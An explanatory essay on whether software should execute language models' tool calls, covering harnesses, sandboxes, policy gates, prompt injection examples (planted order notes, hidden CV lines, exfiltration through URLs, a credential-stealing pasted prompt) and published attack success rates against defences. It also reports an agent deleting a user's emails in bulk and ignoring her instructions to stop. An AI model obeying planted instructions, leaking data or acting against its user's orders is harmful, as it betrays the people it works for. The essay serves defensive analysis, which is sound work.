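# Whether Language Models Should Execute Tool Calls, and Whether Containment Reduces the Risk or Only Renames It

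## How a language model's output becomes an action

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. On its own, it can write an email but cannot send it. To let it take actions, developers connect it to software called a harness. The model writes tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as run a command, send a message or refund an order. The harness reads these requests in the model's output, carries them out and returns the results to the model.

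Software now commonly carries out tool calls written by language models. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had built since November 2024 for models to call. Some critics hold that software should not carry out what a language model writes, at least where the result matters. Defenders answer that restrictions enforced outside the model make the risk tolerable, and the critics reply that such restrictions only rename the danger. Much of the argument depends on who or what performs each step, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

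### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer its customers. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund on order 4417.

The harness first assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools, a description includes a name, a schema listing the tool's arguments and their types, and usually an explanation in ordinary language. The shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount. The model never receives the tool's code. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's system inserts tool descriptions into the model's instructions as text, and the developer pays for them by the token like any other input.

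The model then generates a continuation, which its developers have trained it to write as a reply to the customer or as a tool call. Here it writes a tool call, made up of the refund tool's name and the arguments 4417 and 60. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, a special token ends the call, and the surrounding program stops generating when that token appears. The call is still only a short string of characters in a computer's memory, and if the program ended here, the customer would not get a refund.

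The harness determines what happens next. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this component as "a regular, deterministic program", meaning that it follows fixed rules and does the same thing every time it gets the same input. It can compare the call with the shop's rules, or hold it until an employee approves. It can also check almost nothing. The sample program in OpenAI's guide fetches a horoscope and checks only that the model has called the horoscope function, which is enough for that task.

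If the call passes, the harness runs the refund code with the shop's credentials, and $60 goes back to the customer. The harness adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again on all of it. The model may then write another call, perhaps for a return label, or a message telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers and the developer usually learns afterwards what ran, but the steps happen in the same order.

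Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". This is true, and it matters because every action has to pass through ordinary code, the harness, which can refuse it. But this is weak reassurance if the harness runs every call it receives. Whatever shapes the model's text then also shapes the action, which may follow within a few milliseconds. Because the model only writes the calls, the phrase "models executing tool calls" is loose, and the disagreement is about whether other software should execute them.

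### Agents and the limits around them

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The shop's refund system is a small agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a larger one that transcribes photos of a user's receipts from a business trip, sorts the expenses and files them. When the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. Nobody wrote out that sequence beforehand. The model's output at each step determines the next step, which makes agents attractive but also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

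A side effect is a change that a tool makes to something outside the conversation. Brooker's examples include altering a file, making a payment and starting a 3D print. Generating text, by contrast, "doesn't do anything". A tool can also have side effects that are missing from the description the model received. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described only as writing a file, whose code also sends each file's size to a logging service.

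Developers and users limit side effects in several ways, including permissions and sandboxes. Permissions are rules on which tools an agent may use, on what data and with whose authority. For example, a user of Anthropic's products can let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, network and programs an agent's code can reach. If a programming agent runs in a sandbox that holds a copy of one project, a mistaken delete command destroys only the copy.

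A policy gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. Brooker's example, which suits the shop, is a rule that a refund may not exceed the original purchase price and that each order may have only one refund. With that rule, the shop can work out the most it could lose to refunds, whatever text reaches the model. The rule does not check whether the lamp was broken, so the gate allows a false claim for $60 just as it allows an honest one.

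Containment covers all limits enforced outside the model: permissions, sandboxes, policy gates and restrictions on network access. A sentence in the shop's instructions telling the model never to refund more than $100 is not containment, because it is more text for the model to process and may not have the intended effect.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

In the refund example, the shop wrote the instructions, a programmer wrote the tool description, the customer wrote the complaint and the payment system supplied the result. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. In OpenAI's published format, markers divide the sequence into messages and assign each a role. The roles have an order of authority, with the system message at the top and tool results at the bottom. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow this order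 comes from training. No separate mechanism prevents a tool result from influencing the output as an instruction would.

Older technologies had a version of this problem and solved it by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that a redesign in the 1980s ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command.

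In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that instructions cannot be separated from data inside a language model. The model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that operation does not distinguish between the two. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text planted in what a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve the application.

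The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an attacker who emails someone's agent and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a person gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer, whereas prompt injection harms the person the agent works for, who may only have asked for a summary of the day's mail.

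The shop is vulnerable to the same attack. An attacker could use an order's delivery notes to claim that the support team has also approved refunds on several other orders. When a tool fetches the order, the note enters the model's input as part of the result, and the model may act on it in its next call.

Developers mark untrusted text with delimiters and role labels, which helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these markers are not a hard security boundary. One reason, reported by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that the models they examined internally identified the source of a passage largely by how it sounded, even when the role marker contradicted it. Attack success rates vary widely between models and between attackers. David C advises system designers to assume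 the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call.

### What each tool can change

On that assumption the choice of tools sets the size of the possible harm. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, separates tools that only read from those that write within constraints and those that write freely. It also lists reversibility among the things a risk-based ranking should consider. By those two measures, six common tools fall roughly into this order:

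| Tool | What one call can change | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Nothing outside the conversation | Nothing to undo |
| Read-only search | No records, though the query itself goes to whoever runs the search | Not if the query contained a secret |
| File write | Any file the agent has permission to alter | Usually, if a backup exists |
| Email | What other people know or believe, in the user's name | No |
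| Payment | Who holds the money | Sometimes, with help from the bank or recipient |
| Unrestricted command line | Anything the user's account can do, often including all of the above | Depends on the command |

The "read-only" calls in the second row are riskier than the label suggests. A search brings strangers' text into the model's input, which is how injections arrive. It can also send information out. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request, even one that just loads an image, can pass stolen data to an attacker in the URL.

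In a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, the protocol's maintainers write that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. Adam and colleagues observed a risky combination that involved no attacker. A user asks an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku to copy a configuration file, which contains a private key, into a new project and then to publish the project. The agent can publish the key along with everything else, even though each of the two calls does what the user requested.

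The command line comes last because it is hardly a single tool. It accepts any instruction that a person could type. Stein distinguishes such general-purpose tools from narrow ones, and found that use is moving towards them. Tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads count installations rather than actions, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, without data on what the customers' systems did afterwards, so the figure is an estimate. It suggests that most tool calls are minor, even though tools capable of serious actions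 are spreading.

### Using a tool and acting without a person deciding

A payment tool can move the same money whether or not an employee must approve each call. Stein notes more generally that an agent's autonomy comes from the system's configuration, not from which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. If the user turns approvals off, the same model with the same command line works through many steps from a single request.

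Anthropic's analysis scored risk and autonomy separately, each from 1 to 10, and the two often came apart. Calls to move containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy, since the agent was mostly following explicit instructions. Sending out meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. (Some of the calls may have been simulations; Anthropic had no way to tell.)

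People arguing about agents easily confuse whether software should run a model's tool calls with whether a person should approve them first. Someone who says that a language model should never issue refunds may mean that no software should run a refund call that a model wrote. Or they may only want an employee to approve each refund, which is a much milder demand and leaves the tool in place. The Model Context Protocol's specification describes tools as "model-controlled" but also recommends, without requiring it, that a person always be able to deny a call. Removing the tool does not guarantee a human decision either. If an employee pastes a chatbot's suggested command into a terminal without reading it, the command does the same damage as it would through a tool call.

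Critics and defenders of tool-calling agents therefore disagree about two independent questions. The first is whether it is unacceptable in itself for software to carry out what a language model writes, or only for certain tools and without certain safeguards. The second is whether containment makes harm rarer or smaller, or only renames the same danger.

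## The claim that tool calls by language models are unacceptable

The refusal position is the view that language models should not execute tool calls, but its supporters would forbid very different things. The broadest version would bar software from ever carrying out a call that a model wrote. Some critics object only when an agent reads untrusted text and can also take dangerous actions. Others want to keep agents out of fields where a mistake can kill people or endanger a country. Still others would allow tool calls in any field as long as a person stays in charge.

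### A ban on every tool call

No prominent critic appears to defend a ban on all tool calls. Computer Weekly's news report *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* says most authorities think the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using language models altogether, but it dismisses this as no longer possible. That view concerns how to eliminate one kind of attack, not whether the risk is worth taking, and acting on it would rule out plain chatbots as well as tool calls.

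The newsletter writer disesdi, in *The Agentic Control Plane Is Fake*, comes closer to rejecting all tool calls. According to disesdi, nobody can constrain agents because they accept infinitely many possible inputs, and an agent with enough constraints to be safe is only "an automated workflow". One example is a system that reads tenants' messages about leaking sinks and broken lights and forwards each problem to the right tradesperson, a job that disesdi says older and cheaper language-processing methods could do. In the essay, disesdi criticizes vendors who sell software for controlling agents and does not call for an end to tool calls. But if both halves of the argument were right, no agent could be both safe and worth having. A blanket ban is best treated as the position a critic would reach if every restriction on agents failed.

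### Untrusted text combined with dangerous powers

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, gives the most exact conditions for refusing tool calls. In a July 2026 brief, its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could run an attacker's program on a user's machine when the user asked them to check someone else's code for security problems. According to The Hacker News (2026), both products were in an optional mode that lets them approve their own commands, and no sandbox separated those commands from the machine.

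Milanov and Khlaaf recommend against any agent that takes in untrusted data if at least one of these is also true:

- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- It has access to a security-critical environment, which may be its host machine, its configuration files, or remote services that it can call.
- Its output goes into an automated pipeline that does not sanitise its input, meaning that nothing checks or cleans the data first.
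- Its output informs security decisions or safety-critical ones.

These conditions cover many systems. The shop's refund agent reads customers' messages and calls a remote payment service, so on a literal reading AI Now would advise against it, even though it cannot run code. A model with no tools, which only summarises inspection reports, meets the last condition if an engineer relies on its summary to decide whether a bridge is safe. But the recommendation does not cover an agent that sees only text from its own developers, however much power it has.

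Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison endorses, is more permissive. Its diagram has three overlapping circles, for untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. The area where all three overlap is labelled "danger", and the areas where only two overlap are labelled "lower risk". An agent might read strangers' code and run it on a machine that holds no secrets and nothing of value. AI Now would advise against this because it combines untrusted data with code execution, but Meta's diagram puts it at lower risk. The two recommendations differ here only if the sandbox really does keep the agent away from secrets, so the disagreement depends on how far one can trust a sandbox.

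Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has called AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging, according to Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports her reasoning that an agent with near-total access to a device can read messages before encryption or after decryption, so encrypting them in transit does little to protect them. This problem would remain even if the model never fell for a planted instruction. Her objection depends on that broad access, so it would not apply to an agent that can only look up train times.

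### Fields where mistakes cost lives

Milanov and Khlaaf also write that agentic AI is "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains", and they advise organisations not to use it for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. They argue that limiting an agent's autonomy may leave attackers fewer openings, but that deployers will struggle to resolve problems that come from the model's design.

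Government agencies take a similar position on industrial control. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary guidance with other US bodies and agencies from five more countries. The guidance covers operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as dams and wastewater treatment. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They list prompt injection among the risks, but they base this advice on reliability, since a model may fabricate a plausible answer and mislead an operator.

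The agencies rule out a role for language models in safety decisions, with or without tools, but they do not reject agents as such. They describe language models working in a company's business network, possibly on data exported from the control systems, and recommend one-way transfers to keep attackers from reaching the machinery through the AI system. The argument against a role in safety decisions has the advantage that it can hold even if prompt injection is completely solved, because even a low rate of ordinary errors may be too high where one wrong decision can flood a valley.

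### A person in charge

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to giving up human control entirely. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They arrange systems on five levels:

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
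| Router | When each function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what arguments | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and executing new code | Nothing |

Tool calls are in the middle of this scale, and Mitchell and colleagues do not oppose them. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. At every level except the highest, they write, developers control the code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell called for innovation in guardrails, security and privacy, which suggests she thinks guardrails can work.

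Their central claim is that the more control a user cedes, the greater the risk to people. They collected statements about agents from companies, industry surveys and news articles, listed 14 values, and judged how greater autonomy affects each one. They concluded that it raises the risk for privacy, safety, security and flexibility, and brings both benefits and risks for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance. They reached these conclusions by reasoning, without measurements, and the claim holds better as a tendency than as a rule. For example, a multi-step agent with only a calculator and a train timetable runs with less human control than a single call to a payment tool, but it can do less damage.

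It is also unclear what counts as full autonomy. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table mentions only creating and executing new code. Claude Code in a sandbox creates and executes new code, so it is fully autonomous by the table's wording, but not by the text's definition, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale on which only systems that can perform all tasks without oversight or control are fully autonomous. It adds that such agents are not yet in operation.

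Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, object to AI systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. They say they are "not against autonomous AI but fully autonomous AI". Most of their twelve arguments concern risks such as deception, bias, job losses and threats to humanity, and they mention prompt injection only briefly. They would accept a refund agent that pursues the shop's objectives under suitable oversight, and they leave developers to decide what oversight is suitable. They argue that company safety protocols are not enough because these "do not guarantee AI safety", but the human oversight they recommend does not guarantee it either.

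*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so they can keep a person in charge without weakening the model. The demand for human control is therefore the easiest objection to satisfy, at least in theory, but AI Now doubts that tired or hurried people can oversee an agent well enough to help.

### The argument, premise by premise

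Several of these critics rely on parts of the same argument. In its general form it goes like this:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
2. A tool turns the model's errors into harm.
3. Training cannot remove the flaw.
4. An unreliable component must not hold authority.
5. Therefore tool calls by language models are unacceptable.

The claim about instructions and data has good support. David C described the lack of any built-in distinction between them, and there is also experimental evidence. The blogger jeybird248 (2026), in *You Cannot Secure a System That Believes Everything It Reads*, describes an experiment in which researchers added a single malicious tool description to a library of 9,650 tools. Rewording a description could make models 12 times as likely to choose the attacker's tool. A description is supposed to be information about a tool, but this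 one worked as an instruction to use it.

A model's error can also cause harm through a tool when no attacker is involved. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, and ignored her instructions to stop. She had told it not to act without her approval, but that instruction was only text in the model's input, and the software around the model could evidently delete emails without asking her. If ordinary code had held each deletion until she confirmed it, the same error would have done no harm.

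Critics sound too certain that training cannot fix prompt injection. They do have some support from OpenAI, which sells agents and wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. A passage that Willison (2025) quotes adds that attackers can imitate whatever developers use to mark authority, such as delimiters or claims of priority. In AI Now's test, an attack written for one model also worked unchanged on three others, one of them from a different company. The test shows that models of mid-2026 share a weakness, but not that the weakness is permanent.

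The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection "unsolvable" in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, but they also write that science does not know how much of the problem is inherent in the models and how much comes from the way developers train them. The practical case against tool calls needs only the weaker claim that nobody can yet rely on training to prevent these attacks. Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

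The rule that unreliable components should not hold authority depends on what "authority" means. If a component holds authority whenever its output influences what happens, the rule is too strict for anyone to follow, since hospitals act on laboratory tests that are sometimes wrong and shops act on what customers tell them. The rule is sensible if a component holds authority only when its output takes effect unchecked, but then a refund call that has to pass a policy gate does not break it, because the gate determines whether the call takes effect. To get from the sensible rule to a ban on tool calls, the critic has to add that nothing outside the model can limit the harm to an acceptable level.

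Few critics say outright that tool calls by language models are unacceptable, but disesdi does, arguing that nobody can constrain a system with infinitely many inputs. A policy gate, however, checks the calls that come out, so it does not have to anticipate the inputs. The remark that a constrained agent is only an automated workflow also undermines the argument, because it implies that someone could constrain the agent but that the result would be poor value.

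AI Now's brief states that the mitigations safety engineers commonly deploy will fail against its attack, but the products in its demonstration ran without a sandbox, so it cannot show that sandboxes would fail. Other people who think injection is unsolved draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Discussing a different attack in August 2026, Willison (2026) agreed that the only safe way to run an agent that might face an attacker is in a sandbox, with limited network access and no credentials within reach. jeybird248 thinks agents are useful and wants permissions that cover exactly the current task and expire with it. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code and rejects language models only case by case, saying that one may be the wrong choice where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

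### Four tools

A single acceptable arrangement is enough to refute the claim that tool calls are inherently unacceptable. David C's worst-case rule, which is to imagine that the attacker can use the tool directly, is a good way to look for such an arrangement.

The blanket claim is false, because a calculator is an acceptable tool if an attacker who controls the model can use it only for arithmetic. The model may send it the wrong numbers, and someone may rely on the result, but models also get sums wrong without a calculator, and probably more often. This argument doesn't cover a "calculator" that passes whatever it receives to a programming language's interpreter, which gives an attacker the same access as a command line.

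If nothing in the model's input is secret, a read-only search of public pages exposes nothing that an attacker couldn't find with the same searches, and the worst result is a misleading answer. The risk is greater when the conversation contains private data, because the model can be tricked into sending it out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack in which an email contained instructions for ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI has since added a check for links and searches that would send out information learned in the conversation. When the check finds one, the system asks the user first or blocks the request.

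Suppose the shop keeps the refund tool's limits of one refund per order and no more than the purchase price, caps refunds at $500 a day, and pays them only to the card that made the purchase. An attacker in full control of the model could then cost the shop at most $500 a day, and could not pocket any of it without having bought something. Without these rules, the attacker could empty the account. Even with them, the attacker could use up the daily allowance and make honest customers wait. Whether to accept this is an ordinary business decision about a known sum.

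The argument needs the premise that nothing outside the model limits the harm, and this is true when an agent has an unrestricted command line. An attacker who gains control of it can do anything the user's account can do. Willison and AI Now both advise against giving an agent this access if it reads untrusted text. If the command line runs in a sandbox with no network and no credentials, the argument again depends on showing that the sandbox will fail.

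### Browsers and employees

Defenders can also object that the argument would rule out things that nearly everyone accepts. A web browser downloads programs written by strangers and runs them on the user's computer. It cannot reliably tell safe code from malicious code, and running malicious code is what allows it to do harm. Yet few people consider browsers unacceptable, because browsers confine the code on each page.

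David C's point that engineers could fix older flaws by separating instructions from data suggests a reply. A browser keeps a page's code separate from the user's clicks and limits its powers, so an ordinary web page cannot send email from a visitor's account. An agent, however, may act on a page's text with all the user's powers. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an example from OpenAI's testing in which a user asked for an out-of-office message, and the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says an update now catches this attempt.

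The reply is good, but it does not show that agents must work this way. David C cites a proposal that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, much as a browser restricts a web page. But according to The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

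Employees are the closer comparison, because they too receive instructions and lies through the same channel. OpenAI likens its agents to customer-service staff who can issue refunds and gift cards. Employers expect customers to deceive some of these staff, so fixed systems cap what each can give away. In November 2026 Schneier on Security discussed a fraud at luxury hotels, where attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and got fraudulent ones approved. Most hotels would respond by tightening the procedure, and would still let staff handle refunds.

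The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not explain why a deceived model should be worse than a deceived clerk.

Schneier and Raghavan have a better answer. An employee notices who is asking and what the job normally involves, pauses when something seems off, and can say "let me ask my boss". Current models do this badly and are "far more gullible than people". They concede that people also fail, sometimes grotesquely, as when a caller who claimed to be a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The difference is thus one of degree, but scale makes it larger, because a text that deceives one copy of an agent may deceive thousands,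 while a con artist has to work on each employee separately.

Even so, Schneier and Raghavan would let a model take orders at a drive-through restaurant. They would train it narrowly on ordering food and have it pass everything else to a manager.

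## Whether a model can be relied on to ignore planted instructions

The claim that training cannot remove the flaw is the easiest of the critics' premises to test by experiment. Developers train their models to ignore instructions planted in emails, web pages and files, and they publish how often the models fail. The published failure rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to about 91%. The figures are compatible because the tests gave the attackers very different advantages.

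### What the tests count

In a typical test, testers give an agent an ordinary task and plant an instruction in the material it will read. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instruction.

An attacker needs only one success, so developers also report the chance that at least one of 10, 15 or 100 attempts works. Some count the scenarios in which any attempt worked, and that count can be high even when only a small share of attempts succeed. The system card (test report) that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 describes an automated attacker that had 200 tries at each of 40 programming scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but at least one attempt worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

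Test results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed in advance. Gray Swan, a security company, holds public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it compiles a benchmark from attacks that work against several models. The version in Anthropic's card has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. A fixed collection makes models easy to compare, but a model can resist every attack in it and still be hijacked by a new one. Anthropic warns in the card that such collections can give "a false sense of security".

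Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach until something works. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who could adapt to each one. They tested each defence separately, mostly on the benchmarks its inventors had used. Some of the attackers were programs, and others were among the more than 500 people who entered an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the inventors had reported rates near zero.

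Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Their 90% figure is therefore not the chance that an attack on a real product succeeds, and products usually combine several defences. The study gives a strong reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate that comes only from a fixed list of attacks, though it does not show that training can never work.

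### From one attempt to a hundred

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on another Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts.

Suppose each attempt had the same 0.1% chance and the attempts were independent, meaning that the result of one made no difference to the others. The model would resist one attempt with probability 0.999, and all 100 with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one success would be:

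1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure is lower, but some of the gap may be due to rounding. If "about 0.1%" means 0.06%, the same formula gives 5.8%. Any remaining gap might mean that persistence helps attackers less than expected.

But rounding cannot explain every such gap. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, had a success rate of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a better than 90% chance of succeeding within 12 tries, and would have been almost certain to succeed long before the 200th.

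A likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 1-in-70 chance of success in 7 scenarios out of 100, and nothing works in the other 93, the average over all attempts is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about three-quarters of the weak scenarios, so the overall rate is 5.3%, close to what Anthropic measured. After 1,000 attempts the rate levels off at 7%, whereas the simple formula predicts 63%. Variation between scenarios always makes the combined rate lower than the formula predicts, though an attacker who learns from failed attempts raises it.

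The lower figure is therefore good news on average, but not for every user. In the invented example, a user whose work resembles one of the weak scenarios faces a 76% chance of a successful attack within 100 tries, and the published average of 5.3% hides this risk. A result for 100 attempts by one attacker also doesn't show what a better attacker could do, or what the same attacker could do with 1,000 attempts.

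Each repeated attempt gives someone another chance to notice the attack, but an attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. The Fable 5.1 card notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, that would hijack one agent on average, and sending it to a million inboxes would hijack about a thousand. A low success rate may therefore be enough for an attacker who has no particular victim in mind.

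### The newest figures

Anthropic's card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September 2026, report results on nearly the same version of Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | Developer | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | OpenAI |
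| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The tests were run with different safeguards switched on, so small gaps between companies mean little. Google's figure comes from a competitor, and VentureBeat noted that Google's own card for the earlier Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presented newer models in November.

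Resistance to planted instructions has improved, but not equally for all users. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In October OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users GPT-6 Sol and its free users GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, by the Chinese journalist 鲍, gives Sol's score on indirect injection as 97.13% and Luna's as 95.80%. If the tests are the same, Luna fails about 20 times as often as Astra.

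The figures also depend on how recently someone updated the test. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the 2.0% rate had risen to 4.8%.

A stronger attacker made a much larger difference. The earlier automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan trained its successor for longer and on more varied attacks, and on the same 40 programming scenarios, the new attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts. Anthropic then added probes, which scan a tool's output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The probes reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

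Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, and it is right that few real attackers could practise on the exact tasks they would later attack. But Gray Swan trained the earlier version of the attacker only against older Claude models. If it did the same with the new version, the test was lenient towards the model in that respect, because an attacker who could also practise on Opus 5 might do better still.

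Fable 5.1 provides the best evidence for the defenders. The new attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against it, but Anthropic runs a separate classifier, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, that passes suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier diverted about 64% of the requests in this test, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so the comparison between the two models is imperfect. Still, it suggests that training can do a good deal to make a model ignore planted instructions, and that a safeguard against one danger can expose users to another.

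In browsers, detectors and other safeguards have often made more difference than a change of model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic had reported rates of 8.0% for the earlier Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. That test used a different adaptive attacker, with 100 tries per environment, so the older model was not necessarily more robust.

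These results support only the weaker form of the critics' premise, that nobody can yet rely on training. Each year's models resist attacks that worked on the previous year's, but a developer who relied on the 2.68% figure for Opus 5 would have badly underestimated an attacker that Gray Swan built within months.

### A harmful request from a deceived user

All of these tests plant the instruction in something the agent reads while it works. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic instead emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as part of an internal exercise that the company describes in its article on containment. The email looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague. Most of the prompt was routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address.

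The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it until it had 25 runs, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of them. Because these runs tested only one prompt, they don't show how often such tricks work in general. But the 96% rate is far higher than the 0.1% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7 on single attempts at ordinary injection.

The difference arises because the defences check where an instruction came from. A model trained against injection learns to distinguish the user's instructions from those in a document the user wanted it to read. Here the user was an employee who had typed in the instruction and wanted the agent to carry it out, but didn't know what one of the steps did. Even a perfect test of the user's intent would have passed the request, because the employee did intend it. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the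 same thing.

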